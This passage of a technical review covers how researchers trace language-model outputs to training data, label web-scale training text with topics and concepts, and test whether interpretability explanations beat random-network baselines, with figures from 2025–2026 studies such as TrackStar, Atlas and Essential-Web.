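An ordinary word search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages it found changed the model less when used for an extra training step. In a smaller experiment with Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact had less effect than those TrackStar chose. This test somewhat favours TrackStar, because the extra step moves the finished model along the passage's gradient, which TrackStar also uses to rank passages. The test also can't show how a passage affected the model during its original training. A model may learn a common fact early, after which further passages about it produce only small gradients.

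Many influential passages were relevant but didn't state the fact. The top passage for a question about a Dutch writer's native language said that he was born in Amsterdam. The top passage for the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra was a record listing for an orchestra from Amsterdam, and the one for Cadillac's home city was a podcast announcement that seems unrelated. Influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, which fits the trend that Grosse and colleagues saw.

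The method can also help diagnose errors. The model gave the wrong answer to 1,592 of the questions. For 28.5% of these answers, TrackStar found a supporting passage, often because the answer was defensible. For example, the benchmark lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian, but the model called him an actor. Most other errors looked like guesses from partial information.

### Documents that teach a method, and exact matches

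In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC to estimate which documents, from a sample of the pretraining data, influenced the answers of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The same documents tended to be influential across mathematical questions of the same type, while the influential documents for factual questions mostly differed from one question to the next. The documents that influenced mathematical answers often demonstrated a method, such as in a formula or code, and rarely contained the answer, which suggests that the models had learned a procedure from many examples. But Sindlinger and colleagues note that even for factual questions, a supporting document was among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases.

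OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds long stretches of a response from one of the institute's Olmo models that occur word for word in the training text. It searches with an extended version of the infini-gram index rather than using gradients, and usually shows the user documents containing those stretches within seconds. The search works for trillions of tokens, and anyone can check that the words match. But a match doesn't show that the document influenced the response, and an exact search can't find a page from which the model learned the same facts in different words.

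### Testing whether influential examples have the right property

The earlier studies had no independent way of knowing which examples should be influential. Sindlinger and colleagues created one by training small GPT-2-style models twice, with and without sentences containing a certain property. If a model learns the property only when those sentences are included, a good influence method should identify them. The team tested three such methods on four points of English grammar and on facts about pairs of entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They ranked sentences by how much more each one supported a correct statement than an incorrect one.

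| Property | Top-ten sentences that have it, at best |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" ("There are few cars") | 86% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation ("not … anymore") | up to 51% |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

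Many of the remaining sentences were related. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, could help a model learn to match "himself" to "the boy". For facts, most were only loosely related. With one method, 66% of the top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned just one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22%, partly overlapping with those groups. The researchers attribute this to the rescaling of gradients, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

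Facts were also hard to trace to particular sentences. The Wikipedia model correctly answered questions on about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training text supported. After the researchers removed the sentences that mention both entities, along with many that mention only one, it got only 261 of those 660 wrong. Since the test was multiple choice, the model may have picked other correct answers based on names or on how common an answer is. Removing sentences about Warsaw helped a model name Prague as the Czech capital, apparently because it became less likely to choose Warsaw instead.

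In ordinary use, nobody supplies a matching incorrect statement. Ranking sentences by the correct statement alone worked nearly as well for facts and for two of the grammar points, but not for reflexives or words that need a negation. The models were small and the researchers trained each with a single random seed, so the percentages may not carry over to large models. The test does show that an example can have a high influence score without having the property someone is asking about.

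### Removing influential sentences and retraining

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked influence scores by retraining. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 points of grammar. For each point, they set aside sentences that directly contain the construction, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the text), and retrained from the same starting values. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words.

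Accuracy fell further without the influential sentences for all 15 points of grammar and all five models, by an extra 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of 12. Removing the sentences selected for one point of grammar typically lowered accuracy on it by 11.4 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on another by only 0.3. These results are the best evidence among these studies that influence scores identify real causes, because the test sentences used to measure the effect had played no part in the selection.

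For five points of grammar, removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing the influential indirect ones. The indirect examples often shared part of the construction's structure. For instance, the models relied partly on sentences like "Louise assumes that Warren is behind it and confronts him" to learn that "her" is correct in "Carla had explained that Samuel has discussed her" and that "herself" would be wrong.

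The result applies to groups of 60,000 sentences and doesn't show that any single sentence's score is accurate. The largest drops also tended to occur where the original models were weakest. On one kind of question, those models chose the grammatical sentence only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. In such cases, removing sentences may have changed a shallow preference rather than knowledge of grammar. The study required 270 trained models and about 5,700 hours of GPU time, so nobody is likely to repeat it with a model a thousand times larger.

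### Following a training run step by step

Trajectory methods trace what happened after the model trained on an example, so they don't need to assume that training reached a minimum. They start with the small change that the example caused in the model's weights at one step and estimate how each later step altered it. In the simplest version, every later step multiplies the change by (I − ηH), where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate (which sets the size of the training steps) and H is the curvature of the loss at that step.

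With a single parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and an estimated curvature of 2, each step leaves 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 80% of the change. If the curvature is really 1.8, each step leaves 82%. The true effect is then 1.28 times the estimate after 10 steps and almost 12 times after 100. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would be only 1.23 times the estimate after 100 steps.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that errors in real networks also grow with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps. The errors often had a more basic cause as well. Existing methods assume plain gradient descent, while most developers train with AdamW, which also uses a running record of earlier gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions' estimates with the actual effect of leaving an example out of one step. The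 table shows the rank correlations.

| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

In a separate test with dattri-LLM, Liu and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.845 for GPT-2 using the AdamW version. That training run lasted 16 steps, covering 512 short passages in batches of 32. The Pythia models trained for 143,000 steps, so the result is weak evidence of how well one can trace an output back to the early pretraining of a large model.

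### Methods that disagree

If several methods picked out the same documents, we could have more confidence in them without retraining the model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, each further trained on five kinds of task. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text-embedding models, and shared words. For each model and task, all the methods ranked the same 1,000 documents.

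Different families of methods ranked training examples very differently, and the correlation between gradient methods and text embeddings was negligible. This pattern was similar across models and tasks, so it probably isn't an accident of one experiment. The rankings differed partly because each family measures similarity differently. Word-based methods often matched documents because they contained the same standard instructions, while gradient methods grouped documents that called for a similar kind of response, such as a refusal.

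Even among gradient methods, rankings that used the inverse curvature matrix had a negligible correlation with rankings by plain gradient similarity. Schoenegger and Roth emphasise that one gradient method's scores could still predict which of two documents another would rank higher. However, their test fits a new rule for each output, and that rule may reverse the order. One method can therefore predict another well even when the two rank the documents in opposite orders and so disagree about which ones supported the output.

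The comparison shows that a list of "influential" documents depends heavily on the method, so someone who wanted to blame or credit a particular source could try several methods until one ranked that source as influential. Because the comparison involved no retraining, it can't establish which family of methods is right.

### Smaller models as stand-ins

Attribution would take much less computation if researchers could calculate influence in a small model and apply the result to a large one. Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), cited by Dai and colleagues, found that changes in training data tend to affect small and large models in correlated ways. But in the examples from Grosse and colleagues, the passages that mattered most to the smallest model were very different from those that mattered most to the largest. Both findings can hold, because a small model may be useful for predicting which data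 improve performance overall but of little use for explaining why a large model gave a particular abstract answer.

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) compares two substitutes for calculating gradients in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The first uses gradients from smaller models in the same family, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The second is a separate text encoder trained to reproduce the large model's gradient rankings. After only 300 training samples, the encoder reproduced those rankings better than either smaller model did, and it was about 35 times faster than calculating gradients in the large model. However, its accuracy drops significantly on unfamiliar kinds of text. It also learns from gradient similarities that leave out the curvature matrix. These similarities only estimate influence, and the encoder inherits their errors.

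### Why an influential example need not be a reason

Chang and colleagues' model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The most influential training passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. That passage may well have contributed to the answer, since the model could have guessed the city from an Ethiopian name. But someone who read only that passage would have no reason to expect "Addis Ababa". The answer is explained by a link between certain names and Ethiopia, a pattern that is spread over many passages and not stated in any one of them.

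When an attribution method picks out a passage that looks irrelevant, it is also hard to tell whether the passage is an unexpected cause or the method is wrong. Linking the model's knowledge of Cadillac to a podcast is probably an error, but the passage about the professor might look like one too if nobody noticed the shared name. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest testing attribution methods on grammar, because linguists already have theories about which sentences should help, though no such theory exists for most of what a large model does.

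The list of examples can also be far too long to read. Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence on each answer. In a search of 10 million passages, the top 1% is 100,000. To turn those into an explanation, someone has to work out what they have in common, which requires labels for what each document is about.

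## Why is it so hard to label the training data?

Suppose that a feature inside a language model is active on recipes. It may respond to food or to step-by-step instructions, and recipes can't show which because they contain both. To find out, a researcher needs texts that contain only one of the two, such as restaurant reviews and furniture assembly guides, and labels showing which one each text contains. Researchers also need labels to interpret the training passages that influenced an answer. If 30% of those passages are about medicine, that is striking when 2% of all the training text is about medicine, but not when 30% is.

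Both explanations depend on concept labels, human-readable tags for what a text is about or contains. Language models learn without them. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that nothing in this kind of training encourages a model to organise its activations around categories that people recognise. That seems too strong, since such models still develop features for Arabic script and San Francisco. But people had to work out what the texts activating each feature had in common before they could name it.

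### Right answers, contents and preferences

Some labels state the right answer to a task. People don't have to write these for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, because the right answer is always the next token in the text. For narrower tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence argues for or against a proposal, people usually write the labels, and they make mistakes. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes a review of 46 answers that had been counted as model errors because they differed from the human labels. The human label was wrong in a significant portion of them, although most of the disagreements were still model errors.

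Even a perfect set of right answers doesn't show which pattern a model has learned. A spam filter trained on emails marked "spam" or "not spam" might detect offers of money or bad spelling. To find out which, someone has to label what the emails contain.

After pretraining, developers train models further on human judgements of their answers. Typically, a person sees two answers and picks the better one. The label records the choice but not the reason, which could be that the answer was correct, polite or long. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that major public collections of these judgements use a single annotator or reduce several opinions to one consensus label. If six out of ten people prefer answer A, the label is simply "A". To find out what the model learned from such choices, a researcher must still label the answers for length, tone and content.

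### Reading a trillion tokens

A trillion tokens is about 750 billion words. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take about 52 million hours, or 26,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. At $20 an hour, the reading alone would cost about a billion dollars in wages, and measuring disagreement between labelers requires at least two people to read the same text.

Computers have largely removed this obstacle. A large model labels a sample, and a small, fast classifier learns from those labels to label the rest. In Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a classifier with 0.5 billion parameters filled in twelve fields, such as subject, type of page and educational level, for 23.6 billion web pages. The pages contain 24 trillion tokens, which would take one person 625,000 working years to read. Labeling them took about a week on 512 graphics processors.

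Most developers keep their training text private, so outside researchers can't label it, however fast the labelling method is. *Essential-Web v1.0* describes a trend towards even less openness. Outsiders can label a public collection of web pages instead, but they can't check how closely it resembles a particular model's training text.

### No agreed list of concepts

Labelling was easier for image researchers. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts web text with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose makers planned a hierarchy of concepts and collected pictures to fit it. In 2020, researchers introduced concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts chosen by people and then calculate the answer from them. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might be wing colour and beak shape, and the answer would be the species. Training such a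 model requires a label for every concept as well as the right answer. This is feasible for a few dozen properties of birds, but harder for text because nobody has a complete list of what people write about.

Wettig and colleagues chose 24 topics and 24 formats for labeling web pages. Mathematics falls under science and technology, and a recipe counts as a tutorial. They merged comment sections with discussion forums because the model that applied the labels had low confidence in distinguishing them. These decisions are reasonable, but another team could make different ones, and explanations based on the labels can use only the distinctions on the list. For example, these topics can't show that a feature responds to geometry but not to chemistry.

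Having a program group the pages doesn't solve the labeling problem. When Wettig and colleagues sorted pages into 24 clusters by the similarity of their vectors, the clusters matched topic much more closely than format. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the overlap was 0.46 with topics and 0.13 with formats, and using 576 clusters hardly changed this. Such clusters might separate pages about food from pages about furniture, but would be much worse at separating recipes from restaurant reviews.

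A longer list of concepts is also harder to use because one text can contain many of them. A recipe for a diabetic child's birthday cake is about baking, health and family, and may also be cheerful. An annotator with 24 topics has to decide which is most prominent, but no annotator will consider each of 33,000 concepts for every text, so a missing label may mean that the concept is absent or that nobody thought of it. Using a model as the annotator doesn't remove the problem. According to *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), language models can match or outperform paid crowdworkers on many fairly objective tasks, but have trouble telling categories apart as their number grows.

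### Annotators who disagree

Researchers often measure disagreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people each mark 10% of a set of documents as "sport". If they chose at random, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the documents. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

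Essential AI had six people label 1,150 web pages for subject, type of page, depth of reasoning and educational level. The average kappa between two people ranged from 0.38 to 0.54. Judgements about feelings and attitudes can be even less consistent. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites a kappa of 0.27 for a dataset of emotions and 0.46 for one of hate speech.

Training annotators doesn't necessarily make their labels reliable. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), annotators who were not native English speakers spent a semester learning to identify evaluative language, with homework and group discussions. Agreement was still too low for either their labels or a model's to be reliable training data for a classifier. Clearer instructions might have helped, since the guidelines didn't say whether to mark implied judgements as well as explicit ones.

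Specialised data is also hard to label. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares several rounds of people marking errors in translations. The overlap between rounds had an F1 score of at most 0.51, so if two people each marked 100 words, at most 51 would be the same. In long, nearly perfect translations, they often disagreed about whether a small flaw was an error at all. In *METC* (2026), a study of software that classifies grammatical errors, twelve professional annotators judged the software's labels. Pairs of annotators agreed about 65% of the time on English, and the annotators marked 309 of 1,600 assignments as impossible to annotate.

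Few people are qualified to judge whether a page about quantum chemistry is correct, and such judgements are also hard for strong language models. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, DeepSeek-V3's average agreement with two other models, measured by kappa, was 0.92 for a web page's broad subject but 0.60 for its technical correctness, the lowest of the twelve fields.

Hiring more annotators resolves only some disagreements. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes differences in what annotators believe the right label is from inconsistency in how they apply those beliefs. More votes average out the inconsistency, but they can't resolve the differences in belief. For example, annotators may have to decide whether a statement about religion is factual or evaluative. According to *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025), people would probably agree on how to classify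 a claim that some religions are the most peaceful, but disagree about less obvious cases, partly along demographic lines. If people can't agree on which texts contain hate speech, they also won't agree on whether a feature detects it.

### From free-form tags to 33,000 concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, wanted to label the concepts in a model's training text. Madsen and colleagues found no suitable list of concepts. A dictionary of 40,000 common words, for example, lacks ideas that take several words to express. So the researchers built Atlas, a system that derives the list from the text itself.

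They began with 6.6 million documents, balanced across web text, academic and encyclopedic writing, mathematics, code, and question-and-answer text. A program cut these into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code, because a label for a long document can miss much of its content. Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, then wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk in its own words. For a passage about a fishing trip in the Pokémon series, the tags included "anime", "storytelling", "lighthearted" and "fishing-techniques". This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

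To turn the tags into concepts, the team converted each distinct tag into a vector and sorted the vectors into 80,000 clusters to group similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". Mistral rated how well samples of tags from each cluster fitted together, and the team discarded about 17,000 clusters with low ratings. Mistral gave each remaining cluster a short name and a one-sentence description. Several rounds of merging near-duplicates then reduced the list to over 33,000 concepts.

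Finally, the team trained a much smaller model to predict the concepts directly from a chunk. It learned from 2.3 million chunks whose tags already linked them to concepts. It also learned about 126 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to AI alignment, bringing the total to 33,732 concepts and labels. It then labelled 11 billion chunks, containing 1.5 trillion tokens, which would take a person 39,000 working years to read.

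Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, but a different sample of text would have produced a different list. Madsen and colleagues say the share reflects the text and not an editorial choice, but they chose a sample in which academic writing, mathematics and code were three of the five categories. Mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of ordinary web text, according to Essential AI's labels.

Mistral also rated, from 1 to 5, how clearly the tags and concepts were present in the chunks:

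| What Mistral rated | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Tags it had written | 3.62 |
| Concepts derived from those tags | 3.50 |
| Concepts the small model predicted for new chunks | 2.94 |

About 98% of the tags and derived concepts are rated at least 2, which Madsen and colleagues count as a success. But a 2 means only that the concept is weakly present, perhaps just in a surface-level mention. The small model's predictions, which are the ones that matter for the 1.5 trillion tokens, average just below "moderately present". People who rated samples of 50 chunks from the first two stages gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's, so Mistral may have been too strict. These ratings don't measure how many concepts the labels miss.

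### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can invent a convincing name for a group of tags that have nothing in common, and another model may accept the name. Madsen and colleagues therefore tested the names on people. For each concept c, they listed the words w with the highest lift:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

A word's lift for a concept is how common the word is in chunks with that concept, divided by how common it is in all chunks. If "offside" makes up 0.05% of the words in chunks about football and 0.0005% of all words, its lift is 100. The lift of "the" would be close to 1.

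In the first part of the study, nine people saw word lists for 100 concepts without the concepts' names. The concepts were chosen to cover all the main subject areas. The annotators named each concept themselves and rated whether its list formed a recognisable concept. Of 303 responses, 55% gave a rating of 4 or 5, 27% a 3, and 17% a 1 or 2. For 53% of the concepts, the annotators all agreed on whether the list was coherent. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if they always gave the same list the same rating, was 0.43. Many of the lists therefore had a recognisable meaning, but a sizeable minority didn't.

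In the second part, eight people rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 | 205 |
| People in the first part | 3.50 | 402 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 | 205 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 | 205 |
| Deliberately generic name | 1.62 | 8 |

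In direct comparisons, the Atlas name beat a human one with a probability of 0.62. This is good evidence that the names aren't arbitrary, especially since Atlas's lead was larger for word lists that people had found coherent. It is weaker evidence that Mistral names concepts better than people do, because Mistral saw 50 to 100 tags from each cluster and the people saw only the word lists.

The 34 concepts are about 0.1% of the full list, and the researchers say the study supports their naming method, not every individual name. They add that some concepts require expertise the raters may not have had. The raters also saw words instead of documents, so the study doesn't test whether a chunk labelled with a concept contains it. People checked that only in the samples of 50 chunks, which didn't include the small model's predictions.

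### Other descriptions of web text

Several other projects have labelled large collections of text since 2025. *propella-1* (2026) describes small models that label several properties of a document at once, processing 27 documents per second on one graphics processor. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) presents a smaller dataset that Guide Labs made with a version of Atlas and released publicly. Its concepts cover the content, tone, key entities and purpose of each chunk.

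| Dataset | Amount of text | What gets a label | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebOrganizer (Wettig and colleagues, 2025) | 200 billion tokens | web page | one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats |
| Essential-Web (2025) | 24 trillion tokens | web page | 12 fields, with up to two labels each |
| propella-1 (2026) | over 3 billion documents in 57 languages | document | several properties |
| FineWeb Atlas (2026) | 10.2 billion tokens | chunk | 16,790 concepts |
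| Atlas (2026) | 1.5 trillion tokens | chunk | 33,732 concepts and other labels |

How detailed the labels should be depends on what someone wants to explain. To estimate how much of a training text is about medicine, one label per page is probably enough. To find out what the passages that influenced an answer have in common, a researcher needs finely distinguished labels for short passages.

Small classifiers add errors of their own. Wettig and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter classifier to imitate the labels of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the small one gave the same topic 93.5% of the time and the same format 91.8% of the time. Agreement was 80.5% for the worst format category. The large model also changed 2 to 3% of its own labels on those pages when the researchers shuffled the order of the categories and examples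 in its prompt.

Averages can hide larger failures. Essential AI's small classifier came within 3% of its teacher in average agreement with two reference models. But for one field, which records leftover web code and similar debris in a text, raw agreement fell from 93% to 79% and kappa from 0.74 to 0.27.

### How accurate are labels made by models?

Whether a model labels as well as a person depends on the task. All six of Essential AI's annotators agreed more with two language models than with one another. For grammatical errors, *METC* reports that models agreed with people 62 to 71% of the time, about as often as people agreed among themselves. For translation errors, people agreed with one another more than with the models on most measures.

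Even fairly accurate labels can lead to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published social science studies. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from the original human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. In most of the errors, the models' labels hid a real difference instead of suggesting a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for identifying ideology with some models and prompts.

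These models were from 2025 or earlier, and Baumann and colleagues found that more capable ones made fewer such errors, so current models probably do better. But the errors matter for interpretability, because researchers make the same kind of comparison when they say that a feature is more active on hate speech than on other insults. Researchers can also try several models and prompts until the labels support their explanation. In the study, doing this deliberately could have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect.

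Human labels were the best protection against false positives. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when the researchers combined human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but with some of them, the share of real effects that went undetected rose by up to 60 percentage points.

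### When models label the data that explains models

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors in labels from systematic ones, which consistently push them in the same direction. Systematic errors are more dangerous for an explanation. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 passages, the word "hospital" appears in all 100 passages about medicine, in 50 crime reports and nowhere else. A labelling model that relies on this word marks all 150 as medicine, and a feature that responds to the same word matches the labels perfectly. The feature appears to detect medicine, even though a third of the passages that activate it are crime reports. Random errors would have made the match look worse, which might have made someone suspicious.

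Atlas is vulnerable to this because Guide Labs used Mistral to write the tags, judge the clusters, name the concepts and rate the labels. Guide Labs also used Mistral to judge whether the concepts inside the finished language model match their names. If Mistral gets a concept wrong, it may repeat the mistake at every stage.

A second language model may not catch such mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 agreed on Essential AI's pages with a kappa of 0.81, far above any pair of people. They may have applied the definitions more carefully, or learned the same habits from similar training text. In *METC*, two language models rated the new software slightly above an older tool for English, while the professional annotators rated it slightly below. Two models can therefore agree on a ranking that people don't share, although the differences between the human ratings were within the margin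 of error.

One remedy is to compare labels with something no model produced. Essential AI's researchers picked 42 websites that are almost entirely about mathematics. The larger model that trained their classifier applied the mathematics label to 98% of the pages from those sites, but to only 0.5% of all pages. This is convincing for mathematics, but sarcasm and most of Atlas's other concepts can't be checked this way because no website is devoted to them.

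Researchers can also limit the damage a wrong label does. In *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), a program groups a model's activations, and a version of Mistral Small names the groups afterwards. The researchers treat the names as hypotheses and don't use them to find the groups, so a wrong name can still mislead a reader but doesn't affect the grouping. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a system that needs no concept labels for its main training. One part compresses a model's activations into a few concepts, and another has to use those concepts to predict the text that follows. The researchers still had to test whether people could interpret the concepts.

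Checking Atlas directly would be laborious but possible. Reading 100 chunks for each of its 33,732 labels would take one person about 13 working years, compared with 39,000 for the whole text. Many chunks would need a specialist, and a second reader would often disagree with the first.

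## How can a true explanation be told from a plausible one?

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any account of what it has learned is false. Such networks are therefore a useful test of interpretability methods, and many popular methods produce convincing explanations of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a similar demonstration in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis of the time, they found places in the fish that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because they had tested a great many places without correcting for chance. With 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will look significant even if there is no real effect.

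### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most influence a classifier's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes replacing the classifier's weights with random ones, all at once or one layer at a time, to see whether the map changes. A map that reflects what the classifier learned should change, but some maps still look plausible afterwards. The outline of a bird can look like an explanation of the answer "bird" even if the method has only traced the edges in the photograph.

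Probes, which read a property such as whether a film review is positive from a model's activations, have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes trained on the activations of BERT, an early language model, with probes trained on those of 100 copies of BERT with random weights, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. In every layer, probes on the trained model did much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on the random copies.

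A probe can tell good reviews from bad ones even in a random network, because the network still turns each word into a consistent vector of numbers. "Wonderful" and "awful" get different vectors, and the probe learns which vectors go with good reviews, using information that was already in the sentence.

The result differs between properties. For word classes such as noun and verb, the middle layers of BERT did beat the random copies, though by much less than they beat a simple baseline. Another test used a small Pythia model and tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The vectors that enter the first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variance. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, while the trained layers improved it slightly. The trained model does learn something about geography in its layers, but most of what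 the probe finds was there before the first one. (The researchers kept the original token vectors in this test, and those are themselves a product of training.)

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to describe 100 features from each autoencoder and then to judge, from the descriptions, which tokens activate each feature. These judgements scored similarly for trained and random models in many settings, including most of the largest model's layers.

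In a further version, every token received a new random vector each time it appeared. Scores then fell to about chance, which suggests that the descriptions work as long as a given token always has the same vector. The descriptions may still be correct. A feature in a random network may respond only to "coffee", but this doesn't show that the network has learned anything about coffee.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models that the average description score did not show. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained models, as we would expect if later features are more abstract, and stayed lower in random models.

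### Explanations as estimates

The response that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. An explanation is then a simple stand-in for the model, and researchers judge it by how well it answers questions about the model. They have to state three things: which questions they want answered, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure errors. The quality of an explanation e is its average error:

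L(e) = average over questions q of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

A question can be about ordinary behaviour ("What does the model output for this prompt?") or about an intervention ("What would it output if this neuron were set to zero?"). D measures the difference between the answer the explanation predicts and the model's actual answer. Researchers then find the explanation with the smallest average D and report how uncertain they are about it, including any other explanations that fit equally well.

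They should also test the result against a specific alternative, such as a network with random weights. The p-value, which is small if the result would be unlikely under that alternative, is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If the trained network beats all 20 random ones, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If 3 out of 100 random networks match it, p is 4/101, or 0.040. Other comparisons can be used to test different claims. For example, randomising a single block of layers tests whether the result depends on that block. Several of these comparisons take no more than one run of the model, so they are practical even for very large models.

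The paper argues that many of the field's improvements so far, such as limits on how complex a probe can be, are in effect statistical remedies. That seems a fair reply to researchers who would say that the field needs better methods more than it needs statistics. The reporting rules would take little work to follow. But researchers could still choose questions that favour a particular explanation, though their choice would be visible. The rules also don't apply to exploratory work, where the aim is to come up with hypotheses.

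### Two explanations for the same behaviour

Correcting for chance removes some false explanations, but others fit the model perfectly. In the paper's minimal example, a network has one input, which is on or off. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if at least one of them is on. One researcher says the network works through A, another that it works through B, and a third that it uses both. To test the claim about A, the first researcher removes B, and the network still gives the right output every time. Removing A instead gives the same result, which supports the claim about B equally well.

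| Situation | Network | "Only A" predicts | "Only B" predicts | "A or B" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input on | on | on | on | on |
| Input off | off | off | off | off |
| Input off, A forced on | on | on | off | on |
| Input off, B forced on | on | off | on | on |

Ordinary behaviour can't distinguish the three explanations. Choosing the simplest would rule out the correct one and leave the other two tied. Forcing A and B on separately shows which explanation is correct, but only because someone knew which parts to force. In a large model, the alternative route may be anywhere and may operate only on some prompts.

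*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the possible explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is on if exactly one of two inputs is on. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on, or it could check whether each input is on alone and combine the results.

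The researchers found 85 circuits within the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500. They also started from two possible algorithms and looked for them in the activations. They found 159 places where one of the two fitted perfectly, and each algorithm fitted in at least one place.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

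These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, since two circuits count as different even if one just includes an extra neuron. A language model also has to handle far more varied inputs than a network with two switches, which should rule out many candidates, but nobody has shown that only one would remain. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if we only want to predict or control the model. Relying on several works only where they agree, and explanations that fit the same test inputs can lead to very different predictions on new ones.

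### Ablation

If switching off part of the model changes the output, that part had some effect on the output under the test conditions. A probe can't show this, because it may detect information that the model never uses.

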